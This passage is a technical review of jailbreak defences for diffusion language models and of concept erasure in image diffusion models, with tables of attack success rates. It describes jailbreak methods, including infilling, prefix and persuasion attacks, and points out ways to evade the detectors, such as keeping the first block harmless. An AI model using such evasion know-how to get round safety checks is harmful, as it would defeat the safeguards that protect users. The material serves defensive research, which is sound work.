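The method uses two directions, both fitted by the usual difference in means. The gating direction measures how harmful the current state looks. To fit it, Lee and colleagues compare harmful with harmless requests while the whole response is masked, averaging the activations over the masked positions.

For the steering direction, they keep the request fixed and compare a refusal with a compliant answer. They hide the same random positions in both and read the activations only there. They repeat this with 30%, 50%, 70% and 80% of the response masked, and average the four directions:

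$$v_{\text{steer}}\propto\tfrac14\,(d_{0.3}+d_{0.5}+d_{0.7}+d_{0.8})$$

Here $d_\rho$ is the normalised difference, refusal minus compliance, at masking ratio $\rho$. Averaging over $\rho$ gives more weight to whatever distinguishes refusal from compliance at every stage of denoising.

At each step, the method averages the activations of the committed tokens, or of the masked positions if there are none yet, and projects the average $\bar h_t$ onto the gating direction. The result sets a strength $g_t$ between 0 and 1, which scales the push applied to every masked position $j$:

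$$g_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\bar h_t\cdot v_{\text{gate}}-\tau}{\delta},\,0,\,1\right),\qquad h_j\leftarrow h_j+g_t\,\alpha\,r\,v_{\text{steer}}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is 7.0 for LLaDA. If the width $\delta$ were 2, a projection of 6 would lead to no steering, 8 would lead to steering at half strength, and 9 or more would lead to steering at full strength. The constants $\alpha$ and $r$ set the overall strength and scale.

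The gating direction comes from masked positions, but after the first step the method applies it to committed positions, whose activations represent different things. Lee and colleagues don't report how much this mismatch hurts the method's performance.

### The detector and the remasking

After the model finishes the first block of 32 tokens, a logistic-regression classifier with about 4,000 parameters uses the block's average activation to estimate the probability that the response is unsafe. If the estimate exceeds a threshold (0.12 for LLaDA), the method remasks the whole block and 80% of the prompt's tokens. The model then fills in the masked tokens in both while being steered, so it answers a request that it has partly rewritten.

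Lee and colleagues tested the method with three attacks. The prefix attack puts a fixed role-play text before the request, PAP rewrites the request persuasively, and DIJA is the infilling attack from earlier sections. The table gives attack success rates on JailbreakBench, averaged over two judges, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss. The safety reminder is an instruction added to the prompt.

| Model | Defence | Prefix | PAP | DIJA | Average |
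|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | None | 32.7% | 6.2% | 85.5% | 41.4% |
| LLaDA | Safety reminder | 63.7% | 0.2% | 88.4% | 50.7% |
| LLaDA | DiffuGuard | 14.1% | 9.8% | 76.5% | 33.5% |
| LLaDA | Adaptive steering | 0.7% | 4.2% | 63.4% | 22.7% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | None | 41.4% | 5.9% | 74.2% | 40.5% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | Adaptive steering | 4.5% | 4.0% | 71.9% | 26.8% |
| Dream | None | 0.0% | 19.8% | 35.8% | 18.5% |
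| Dream | Safety reminder | 0.0% | 11.8% | 35.5% | 15.8% |
| Dream | DiffuGuard | 35.4% | 34.7% | 56.7% | 42.2% |
| Dream | Adaptive steering | 0.2% | 15.8% | 36.0% | 17.3% |

On LLaDA, the method stops almost all prefix attacks, but infilling still succeeds nearly two-thirds of the time. The small change for infilling on LLaDA-1.5 is unreliable because the success rate without the defense varied widely between repeats. On the other two benchmarks, infilling's success rate against LLaDA-1.5 fell by 16 points (HarmBench) and 12 points (StrongREJECT).

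The comparison with DiffuGuard is less informative because its settings probably didn't suit the way Lee and colleagues ran the models. In their tests, DiffuGuard cut LLaDA's accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 82.5% to 12.7%, whereas Li and colleagues had measured 71.7% with DiffuGuard. On Dream, 68% to 97% of the outputs with DiffuGuard were empty, repetitive or otherwise broken.

Removing one part of the method at a time shows where the protection against infilling comes from:

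| Version, LLaDA under DIJA | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 85.5% |
| Without the detector | 84.0% |
| Without remasking the prompt | 82.0% |
| Without steering | 73.5% |
| Full method | 63.4% |

Nothing should trigger the remasking without the detector, so the 84.0% is effectively the result for steering alone. Steering alone therefore does almost nothing against infilling, although it lowers the rate by another 10 points once the method has erased most of the prompt. Remasking the response but not the prompt also achieves little, presumably because the attacker's text still guides the second attempt.

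Checking after the first block works better than checking later. Attack success, measured with Llama Guard 4, was 59.3% with a check a quarter of the way through and 76% with one at the end. Checking after every block lowered attack success to 52.6% but raised the extra computation from 19.5% to 39.4%.

An attacker who knows about the single early check could keep the first block harmless and then face only the steering, which did little against infilling on its own. Lee and colleagues didn't test such an attacker.

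### The cost to harmless requests

| Model | Defence | Refusals on XSTest | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | None | 11.5% | 82.5% | 34.7% |
| LLaDA | Safety reminder | 84.6% | 80.4% | 35.6% |
| LLaDA | Adaptive steering | 13.8% | 73.0% | 34.5% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | None | 12.0% | 82.5% | 35.6% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | Adaptive steering | 15.0% | 78.5% | 35.8% |
| Dream | None | 32.9% | 33.9% | 16.2% |
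| Dream | Safety reminder | 51.9% | 33.2% | 17.0% |
| Dream | Adaptive steering | 23.7% | 31.7% | 15.6% |

Adaptive steering makes the LLaDA models refuse only a few more of the harmless XSTest questions. The safety reminder, which protected Dream against attacks better than adaptive steering did, makes Dream refuse more than half of these questions.

LLaDA also loses 9.5 points on GSM8K. False alarms could be the cause, since a maths problem is rarely solvable with 80% of it erased. But LLaDA's score on the harder MATH-500 problems hardly changed, so false alarms would have to be much more common on GSM8K.

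Dream's drop in refusals on XSTest is hard to interpret because the judge is instructed to count any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, even an irrelevant one. If the detector flags a dangerous-sounding question and the method erases most of it, Dream may answer a different question without refusing. Lee and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that the method intervenes selectively and preserves benign behaviour, but showing that would require checking whether the answers are relevant.

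### Detection before decoding

A detector can avoid some of these drawbacks by acting before the model generates any text. Hazimeh and colleagues published such a detector, ReFuse, in November 2026. It either blocks a request or lets the model denoise as usual.

ReFuse uses two linear classifiers, both of which read the final layer. One averages the activations over the prompt, in a separate pass without a masked response. The other averages them over 256 empty response positions. A weighted average of the two harm scores decides whether to block the request:

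$$\lambda\,p_{\text{prompt}}+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{response}}\ge\tau$$

Hazimeh and colleagues trained the classifiers on 1,024 harmful and 1,024 harmless requests, and chose $\lambda$ and $\tau$ using part of the same data, without seeing the test attacks. They tried nine kinds of harmful prompt. The table shows three of them and the average over all nine.

| Model | Detector | PAIR | ReNeLLM | DIJA | Average of nine | Refusals on XSTest |
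|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | None | 100% | 100% | 97.1% | 63.3% | 12.2% |
| LLaDA | Prompt only | 1.7% | 23.3% | 63.4% | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| LLaDA | Response only | 30.0% | 39.4% | 6.3% | 11.6% | 20.0% |
| LLaDA | Both | 0.6% | 14.4% | 8.6% | 3.3% | 15.6% |
| Dream | None | 96.1% | 100% | 94.3% | 44.3% | 28.3% |
| Dream | Prompt only | 3.3% | 88.9% | 79.4% | 20.3% | 28.3% |
| Dream | Response only | 46.7% | 100% | 44.0% | 32.4% | 32.8% |
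| Dream | Both | 2.2% | 87.2% | 22.9% | 13.2% | 33.3% |

The two classifiers miss different attacks. Reading the prompt works well against PAIR, while reading the empty response works much better against infilling.

It is less clear what the empty positions contain, but the response classifier seems to track harm more than refusal. Its median score was 0.998 for harmful requests that the model went on to answer and 0.008 for harmless requests that the model refused. A classifier that only predicted refusals would have given low scores to the harmful requests that the model answered.

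Much of that information may come from the prompt. Chiu and Liu (2026) trained probes to predict whether LLaDA and Dream would solve a task in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*. Before denoising began, these probes did about as well as a probe on Qwen2.5's last prompt token. During denoising, they improved by 0.08 to 0.11 on reasoning and coding tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the same holds for safety, a later check would have more information, but Lee and colleagues found that it would also leave less time to change the answer.

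ReFuse also reports that a learned detector can be copied from one model to another. A detector trained on LLaDA-1.5 and applied to LLaDA left an average attack success rate of 4.3%, compared with 3.3% for LLaDA's own detector. In the other direction, LLaDA's detector did slightly better on LLaDA-1.5 than the one trained there, at 2.6% compared with 4.0%. But LLaDA-1.5 is only a further-trained version of LLaDA, so these results show that a detector still works across a round of preference training, not that it works in a separately trained model.

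The same detector worked with different remasking rules, but it worked less well on longer responses. The infilling attack's success rate rose from about 1% at 64 tokens to 15–17% at 512, although its success rate without the defense barely changed.

Hazimeh and colleagues also tested an attacker who can see the detector's score, by showing ReFuse's score to the model that rewrites requests in PAIR. After nine rounds of rewriting, the attacker had obtained a harmful answer for 11.1% of the goals. This attacker could only adjust its prompts by trial and error. They didn't test one who has the weights and can optimise a prompt directly against both classifiers.

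### The energy-landscape analysis

*Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) describes jailbreaks as movement between a region of safe answers and a region of harmful ones. The paper's detectors need no training. They use the model's output scores instead of the residual stream, so they are representation-level tools only in a loose sense.

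The starting point is the balance between refusal words, such as "sorry", and compliance words, such as "sure", when the whole response is masked. Summing their probabilities over all response positions gives

$$R_0=\frac{\sum_i P_i(\text{refusal words})}{\sum_i P_i(\text{compliance words})}$$

A high value means that the model leans towards refusing. During denoising, Bach and colleagues take the logarithm of this ratio at each masked position and add the results to get a "safety energy gap". In their account, a jailbreak succeeds by pushing the gap from positive to negative. They prove that if it falls from $+\delta$ to $-\delta$ between times $t_1$ and $t_2$, the model's predictions must change by a minimum amount, which they call kinetic energy:

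$$\text{energy}\ge\frac{4\delta^2}{(t_2-t_1)\,m\,G^2}$$

Here $m$ is the largest number of masked positions in that period, and $G$ limits how much a change in the predictions can move the gap. Doubling $\delta$ quadruples the minimum, so a model that leans more strongly towards refusal should be harder to push past refusal undetected.

They look for this movement with two further signals. One is how quickly all the predictions drift from their initial values in the first half of denoising, and the other is how quickly the energy gap falls in the first quarter. The combined detector flags a request if $R_0$ is unusually high or either change is unusually fast.

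The proof doesn't establish Bach and colleagues' claim that the three signals cover every route by construction. It gives a minimum amount of change for a crossing, but they acknowledge that harmless answers can also involve large changes. An attack that starts with a low $R_0$ needs no crossing, and the detector only flags high values. Infilling comes close to this case. A random infilling attack had a higher $R_0$ than a random harmless request only 17% of the time on LLaDA and 11% on Dream, so by this measure the attacks usually looked safer than harmless requests.

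The results also depend heavily on how they are measured. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless request. The last column shows how many attacks the detector catches when it flags about 5% of harmless requests. PAD is an attack that plants fixed text at several points in the response.

| Model | Attack | AUROC | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Direct harmful request | 0.83 | 75% |
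| LLaDA | Harmful text planted at step 8 | 0.96 | 84% |
| LLaDA | PAD | 0.87 | 14% |
| LLaDA | DIJA | 0.87 | 8% |
| Dream | Direct harmful request | 0.86 | 78% |
| Dream | Harmful text planted at step 8 | 0.96 | 94% |
| Dream | PAD | 0.95 | 85% |
| Dream | DIJA | 0.90 | 56% |

On LLaDA, the detector misses 92% of infilling attacks at this threshold, despite an AUROC of 0.87. Attacks and harmless requests score differently on average, but their scores overlap in the range where the threshold must sit to keep false alarms low. Training a simple classifier to combine the signals raised the share of attacks caught from 21% to 54%, with a false-alarm rate of up to 10%.

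Detection on LLaDA also fell as responses got longer, from 82% of direct harmful requests at 64 tokens to 32% at 512. When the prompts were in Chinese but the word lists were in English, detection fell to 6%, although LLaDA still refused 73% of the requests. Choosing the words automatically from Chinese examples restored the step-0 signal's AUROC to 0.96.

To test evasion, Bach and colleagues varied the strength of PAD and the timing of the planted text. They report that every setting that evaded the detector also failed to produce harmful content. This can only refer to average rankings for each setting, because individual attacks often go undetected at a practical threshold. In tests by Hazimeh and colleagues, infilling succeeded on 97% of requests against undefended LLaDA, so most of the 92% that the detector misses would probably succeed. Bach and colleagues leave testing against attackers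 who deliberately optimise against the detector to future work.

### Why Dream gains so little

Lee and colleagues' method lowered average attack success by 18.7 points on LLaDA but only 1.2 on Dream, partly because attacks succeeded less often on Dream even without the defense. The prefix attack never worked on undefended Dream, but it accounts for more than half of the average improvement on LLaDA.

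For infilling, the rate without the defence depends on the judge. Llama Guard 4 labelled 64.3% of undefended Dream's answers unsafe, but gpt-oss counted 7.3% as successful attacks. With the defence, the Llama Guard figure fell to 60.7% and the gpt-oss figure rose to 11.3%. Llama Guard may be flagging harmful text supplied by the attacker, while gpt-oss scores how convincing and specific the answer is. If the gpt-oss figures are accurate, Dream had little room to improve because few attacks succeeded even without the defence.

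A separate test suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested what appears to be an earlier version of the method, which subtracts a harmful direction early in denoising and later remasks individual risky tokens. Undefended Dream gave harmful answers to 82.0% of infilling attacks according to the HarmBench classifier and 80.7% according to Llama Guard 3. With the defence, the HarmBench figure fell to 68.0%, but the Llama Guard figure rose slightly to 82.3%. So the gain can be small or absent even when there is plenty of room for improvement.

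The text also became less coherent. Its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to another language model, rose from 11.4 to 45.9. In a separate test on LLaDA's base model, perplexity rose from 21 to 225 on harmful prompts but only from 17.5 to 21.6 on harmless ones, so a check on harmless prompts alone would have missed most of the damage. Lee and colleagues found few broken sentences with the newer version, but their measure detects only empty, repetitive or non-English output.

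Yusuf and colleagues also tried adjusting token probabilities instead of activations. Their method finds positions whose activations are closer to the harmful average than to the safe one, and shifts the probabilities only at those positions away from a set of unsafe texts. This hardly helped against infilling attacks on Dream either, and 77.7% still succeeded. A variant that corrects every position in the early steps cut refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 55.5% to 17.9%, but harmful answers to the unsafe questions in the same set rose from 0% to 6.9%.

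A weak harm signal in Dream is an unlikely explanation. Lee and colleagues' response detector had an AUROC of 0.992 on Dream and 0.988 on LLaDA, and ReFuse reached 0.9998 on Dream. Bach and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests were further apart in Dream's initial predictions than in LLaDA's. But a detector that separates ordinary requests almost perfectly can still miss attacks. With ReFuse, ReNeLLM still succeeded 87.2% of the time on Dream, and the average attack success rate was barely lower than with a safety reminder (13.2% against 13.9%).

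The steering itself may suit Dream less well. Lee and colleagues say that the gate reads an earlier layer than the one they steer, so that both fit into one pass. Their LLaDA settings match this, with the gate at layer 18 and steering at layer 25, but their Dream settings reverse the order, with the gate at layer 17 and steering at layer 14. This may be a misprint, or the method may have worked differently on Dream.

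They also used the same generation settings for every model. These settings seem to have suited LLaDA better, since undefended Dream solved only 33.9% of the GSM8K problems, while Chiu and Liu measured 61.5% for Dream with longer responses.

Dream may have a more specific problem because of the one-position shift it inherits from its autoregressive origin. It predicts the first token of each gap from the position just before it. In an infilling attack, that position holds text fixed by the attacker, and the method steers only masked positions. The first token of every gap would therefore not be steered directly, even with a perfect steering direction. Steering one position earlier would test this.

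The available data can't isolate the effect of Dream's origin, because Dream is the only converted model in these tests and also differs from LLaDA in training data and safety training. Chiu and Liu give a similar warning about their own comparison, in which Dream's most informative layers roughly matched those of Qwen2.5 on three of four tasks.

There are no measurements of how often the detector fires on infilling attacks against Dream, or of how often the regenerated answers are still harmful when it does. Having both would narrow the explanations considerably. If the detector rarely fires, the problem is detection, and a better steering direction would make little difference.

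## How concepts are erased from image diffusion models

Some defences for LLaDA and Dream teach the model to refuse, and others catch a harmful answer while it is forming. Both leave the model able to write the harmful text. Image models usually have no refusal behaviour to build on, because they produce a picture for any prompt. Since 2023, researchers have therefore tried concept erasure, which changes an image model so that it no longer generates a chosen object, style or kind of content.

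### From noise to image

Most erasure experiments use Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model with three main parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors called embeddings. A denoising network starts from random Gaussian noise and gradually turns it into a compressed image, which a decoder converts into pixels. To train the network, developers add noise $\epsilon$ to a real image and minimise the error in the network's prediction of that noise:

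$$\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$ and $c$ is the prompt's embedding.

In the earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, the denoising network is a U-Net, which processes the image at several resolutions. The prompt enters the network through cross-attention layers, where two matrices turn each text embedding $c$ into a key $W_kc$ and a value $W_vc$. Each layer compares the image features with the keys to determine how much each region draws on each word, and the values supply the content.

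Classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt's effect. At each step, the network predicts the noise with the prompt and without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t)+\alpha\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)]$$

If the unprompted prediction is $(1,2)$ and the prompted one is $(3,2)$, the prompt changes the prediction by $(2,0)$. With $\alpha=7.5$, a common setting, the sampler uses $(16,2)$.

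### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, reversed this difference and trained it into the weights. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the concept's name. The edited model $\theta$ learns to predict the following target when prompted with the concept $c$:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\leftarrow\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)]$$

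$\theta^*$ is a frozen copy of the original model. The first term is its unprompted prediction, which leads to an image of no particular subject. The bracketed term is the change in that prediction when the prompt is the concept's name, and $\eta$ sets how far to move in the opposite direction. With $\eta=0$, the model would learn to ignore the concept's name. With $\eta=1$, the target in the numerical example is $(-1,2)$, which is as far from the unprompted prediction as the original prompted prediction is, but on the opposite side.

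Each training step has four parts:

1. The edited model partly denoises an image, with the concept as its prompt.
2. The frozen model predicts the noise in that image twice, with the concept and without it.
3. The formula combines the two predictions into a target.
4. An update moves the edited model's prediction for the concept towards the target.

Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times. The formula comes from dividing the original probability of an image $x$ by $P(c\mid x)^\eta$, where $P(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the image shows the concept $c$. With $\eta=1$, doubling $P(c\mid x)$ halves the weight on the image. ESD has a fixed target that the model can reach, whereas gradient ascent can increase the loss without limit.

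Guidance then amplifies the erasure. If training leaves the unprompted prediction unchanged, prompting the edited model with the concept at $\alpha=7.5$ gives $(-14,2)$ instead of $(16,2)$.

ESD has two main variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so it mostly affects prompts that name the concept, which makes it suitable for erasing artists' styles. ESD-u trains the other layers, which contribute to generating a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u for nudity because many prompts lead to nude images without mentioning nudity.

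On 4,703 prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, the original model made 796 images with exposed body parts and ESD-u made 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers had retrained at great expense on filtered data, still made 417. Stronger erasure did more damage to unrelated images, measured here by how well a classifier could recognise ordinary objects in them:

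| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Going from $\eta=1$ to $\eta=10$ removes another 9 points of nudity for almost five times the damage.

Objects were harder to erase without affecting other concepts. Across ten models, each with one object erased, the classifier's accuracy on the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, but its accuracy on the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing churches was less effective, with accuracy falling only from 73.8% to 54.2%. In some cases the model still generated church buildings, but without crosses.

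Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users couldn't circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights, but within months *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) recovered erased concepts from models edited with ESD and several other methods.

### Unified Concept Editing

ESD trains on what the network predicts. Bui (2025), in *Erasing Concepts*, distinguishes such output-based erasure from attention-based erasure, which changes how the network projects the text embedding. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, took the attention-based route. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) replaces only the key and value matrices, and finds the new ones with a formula instead of training. For each old matrix $W_{\text{old}}$, it solves

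$$\min_W\sum_{i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W_{\text{old}}c_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

$E$ lists the concepts to erase and $P$ those to preserve. The first sum makes the network treat an erased concept $c_i$ as a substitute $c_i^*$, for example an artist's name as "art", or "nudity" as an empty prompt. The second sum keeps the outputs for preserved concepts the same. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, and the edit takes less than a minute. When the lists are too short to determine a unique solution, the problem needs an extra term. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes a version of UCE that includes one.

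The solution also shows what kind of change UCE makes. Because every target is $W_{\text{old}}$ times some embedding, the old matrix factors out:

$$W=W_{\text{old}}M,\qquad M=\Big(\sum_{i\in E}c_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

$M$ depends only on text embeddings, so it is the same for keys and values in every edited layer. If UCE edits all the cross-attention layers, this is equivalent to applying $M$ to the prompt's embeddings before giving them to the original network. UCE therefore changes how the network processes a prompt and leaves everything else it uses to generate images unchanged. If $M$ is invertible, some embedding still produces exactly the old keys and values for the erased concept, though there may be no ordinary phrase that corresponds to it.

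Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, the erased artist is $(1,0)$, a preserved artist is $(0,1)$ and "art" is $(0.5,0.5)$. Then

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This maps the erased artist to "art" and leaves the preserved artist unchanged. But if another description of the erased style has the embedding $(0.2,1)$, then $M$ moves it only to $(0.1,1.1)$, so the description may still evoke the style.

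Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023) measured this weakness in *Receler* by erasing ten everyday objects and animals, one at a time. After UCE, the erased object appeared in 17.1% of images from simple prompts but in 42.4% from paraphrased ones, such as a description of a stealth bomber for "airplane". They attribute the gap to UCE editing only the parts of the model that process text. But ESD had nearly the same gap (17.1% against 39.9%), so that can't be the whole explanation. ESD also trains only on the concept's name, not on other descriptions of it.

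UCE is precise when prompts use the wording it was fitted to. In the ten-object test that Gandikota and colleagues used for ESD, it reduced accuracy on the erased object to 2.6% and left accuracy on the others at 79.8%. It also erased 100 artists at once with little loss of image quality, but quality collapsed at 500. It removed less nudity than ESD-u in tests by Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (49% against 64%). That 64% is well below the 83% in the original ESD paper, so removal rates from different papers aren't directly comparable.

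### Robust erasure and its cost

Later methods train against attempts to bring the concept back. Receler inserts small modules called erasers, which have 0.37% as many parameters as the U-Net, after the cross-attention layers. Training alternates between finding embeddings that make the model draw the concept again and using ESD's target to teach the erasers to suppress it. A further penalty confines the erasers' effect to the parts of the image where the concept appears.

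With Receler, the erased object appeared in 17.6% of images from paraphrased prompts, less than half the rate for ESD or UCE. Prompts optimised to bring back nudity succeeded 31.2% of the time in one test and 1.1% in another, compared with 54.3% and 55.8% for ESD. Image quality barely changed. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual measure, compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and was 14.10 with Receler and 14.27 for the original model (lower is better). But the original U-Net remains intact, so anyone with the weights could remove the erasers and recover it.

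*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger loss of image quality. Its method, AdvUnlearn, also alternates between attack and erasure. To protect quality, it penalises changes to the model's predictions on 243 harmless prompts. The table shows results for nudity, with attack success measured using optimised prompts.

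| Method | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.2% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | U-Net | 43.5% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.8% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.34 |

Adding adversarial training to ESD cut attack success by 30 points but worsened image quality, raising the FID by 8.3. The penalty recovered most of the lost quality but undid most of the gain in robustness. Training the text encoder instead of the U-Net gave a much better trade-off, although the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 0.311 to 0.290.

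The loss in image quality also depends on the concept. When Van Gogh's style was erased, attacks succeeded 2% of the time against AdvUnlearn and 36% against ESD, and AdvUnlearn's FID of 16.96 was close to the original model's.

The best version of AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder and leaves the U-Net unchanged. The attacks in the table all go through the text encoder, so it makes sense that changing it stops many of them. Anyone who can put the original encoder back would have the original model again.

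A separate text encoder is also easy to copy into another model. When Zhang and colleagues moved their encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.5, attack success fell from 95.7% to 16.2%. The protection transferred less well to two less similar models, Protogen and DreamShaper, where attack success fell from 83.1% to 43.0% and from 90.1% to 61.3%.

Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, argue that repeated attack and defence degrades a model's ordinary abilities. STEREO uses the alternation only to collect adversarial embeddings, then discards the damaged model, returns to the original weights and erases the concept once. The final objective steers the model away from all the collected embeddings and towards a harmless anchor concept. Srivatsan and colleagues report that this largely preserves quality. *SuMa* (2025), which introduces a competing method, finds that STEREO withstands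 attacks on the embeddings but reduces image quality.

Newer work still treats the trade-off as unsolved. *AEGIS* (2026) observes that existing methods typically gain robustness by preserving other concepts less well, or the reverse. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) proposes rating each method by the harmonic mean of its robustness and image quality, so that excelling at one can't make up for failing at the other.

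### Erasing with images as well as text

People can ask for a concept without using its name, so *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses both text and images to erase it. Its method, TICoE, keeps ESD's training target. A language model writes varied descriptions of the concept, and training uses random weighted averages of their embeddings. TICoE also generates reference images with the original model, adds noise to them and feeds them to the U-Net at several scales.

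After TICoE erased guns from Stable Diffusion, optimised prompts brought them back 2% of the time, compared with 20% for ESD and 36% for UCE. TICoE's FID was slightly better than ESD's (30.86 against 31.76). Mixing descriptions seems to contribute more to the robustness than the images do, since the attack succeeded 38% of the time without the mixing and 16% without the image component.

When a method uses images to erase a concept, the model may also learn to avoid anything with a similar shape. Erasing guns with Co-Erasing, an earlier method that combines text and images, reduced the score for drawing cameras from 92.5% to 39.7%. TICoE kept it at 92.1%.

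Broader text coverage can do similar damage. In its supplement, *Beyond Text Prompts* tests UCE with the same set of descriptions as TICoE. Attack success fell from 36% to 20%, but UCE's preservation score, apparently also for cameras, was 39.7%, compared with 87.3% in the main test. In the toy example, redirecting more embeddings would leave fewer directions in which other concepts are unaffected.

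*VisualErase* (October 2026) moves further from the prompt by redirecting the visual side of generation. It describes many existing methods as redirecting generation under text conditions related to the concept.

### Steering in diffusion transformers

Newer image models such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which divides the compressed image into tokens. In FLUX.1, the text and image tokens pass through a shared stack of layers. Activations in that stack can represent the prompt and the unfinished image together, much as LLaDA's activations represent the prompt and the unfinished response. This makes it easier to apply language-model tools such as steering and sparse autoencoders.

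It also makes some older erasure methods harder to use. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because of how that model schedules denoising. The obstacle doesn't seem absolute, since an adapted version of ESD had some effect on Stable Diffusion 3.5 in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

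SafeDIG steers activations without changing the model's weights. It starts with pairs of prompts, one harmful and one minimally reworded to be safe, and subtracts the harmful prompt's activation from the safe prompt's. It can do this in the text encoder, in the middle layers where text and image information combine, or in the later layers closer to the final rendering. A scoring rule ranks these positions by how stable the intervention is likely to be. SafeDIG then trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences.

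To cover a new kind of harm, SafeDIG freezes the autoencoder's encoder, which selects the features, and retrains only the decoder, which turns them back into activations. So the features learned from six categories of harm, including violence and hate, carry over to sexual content within the same model. During generation, SafeDIG changes an activation $a$ in one of two ways:

$$\text{Blend: }a'=(1-\beta)\,a+\beta\,\hat a\qquad\qquad\text{Repel: }a'=a-\gamma\,(\hat a_{\text{harm}}-a)$$

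Blend moves $a$ towards the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat a$. Repel moves it away from $\hat a_{\text{harm}}$, a reconstruction from the harmful features only.

Xue and colleagues generated ten images for each I2P prompt. The table gives the share of all images that were unsafe and the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe image.

| Model | Defence | Unsafe images | Prompts with an unsafe image |
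|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | None | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| FLUX.1 Dev | Adapted ESD | 23.1% | 58.5% |
| FLUX.1 Dev | SafeDIG | 11.5% | 38.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | None | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Adapted ESD | 35.9% | 64.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | SafeDIG | 25.7% | 55.4% |

SafeDIG roughly halves the share of unsafe images, but a user who tried each prompt ten times would still get an unsafe image for more than half of the prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

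In a separate comparison on FLUX.1, steering the middle layers left the fewest unsafe images, at 18.9%, compared with 20.5% for the text encoder and 24.4% for the later layers. The result for the later layers was almost no improvement on the undefended model. The FID rose with depth, from 1.4 for the text encoder to 6.4 for the middle layers and 11.9 for the later layers. Even with steering fixed at the middle layers, 54.3% of prompts still produced at least one unsafe image, which is no better than without a defence. The full method's advantage therefore seems to depend heavily on choosing the position and the type of steering together.

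### What has a counterpart in masked text diffusion

| Part | Image diffusion | Masked text diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Combines noise predictions with and without the prompt | Can combine token predictions with and without the prompt |
| Repeated denoising | Can revise the whole image at every step | Fills in masked tokens and usually keeps them |
| Corruption | Gaussian noise of any strength on every value | Each token is either visible or masked |
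| Reading the prompt | Separate text encoder | The same transformer reads the prompt and writes the response |

Of the image erasure methods, guidance is the closest match for diffusion language models. ESD needs only a prediction conditioned on the concept and one made without it. A masked diffusion model can produce both, so researchers have adapted the idea to unlearning in text.

LLaDA also generates its output through repeated denoising, but its errors can become permanent earlier. An image model can redraw an unwanted shape in later steps because nothing in the image is final until the end, whereas in LLaDA a correction has to come before the sampler commits the token.

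Continuous noise has no direct equivalent in a text model. ESD can reverse a noise prediction because any vector of the right size is a valid prediction, including $(-1,2)$. A text model predicts probabilities, which can't be negative and must sum to 1, so a text version of ESD has to subtract their logarithms instead. The result also has to be a particular token, and a word such as "not" can't be changed slightly the way a painting can be moved slightly away from Van Gogh's style.

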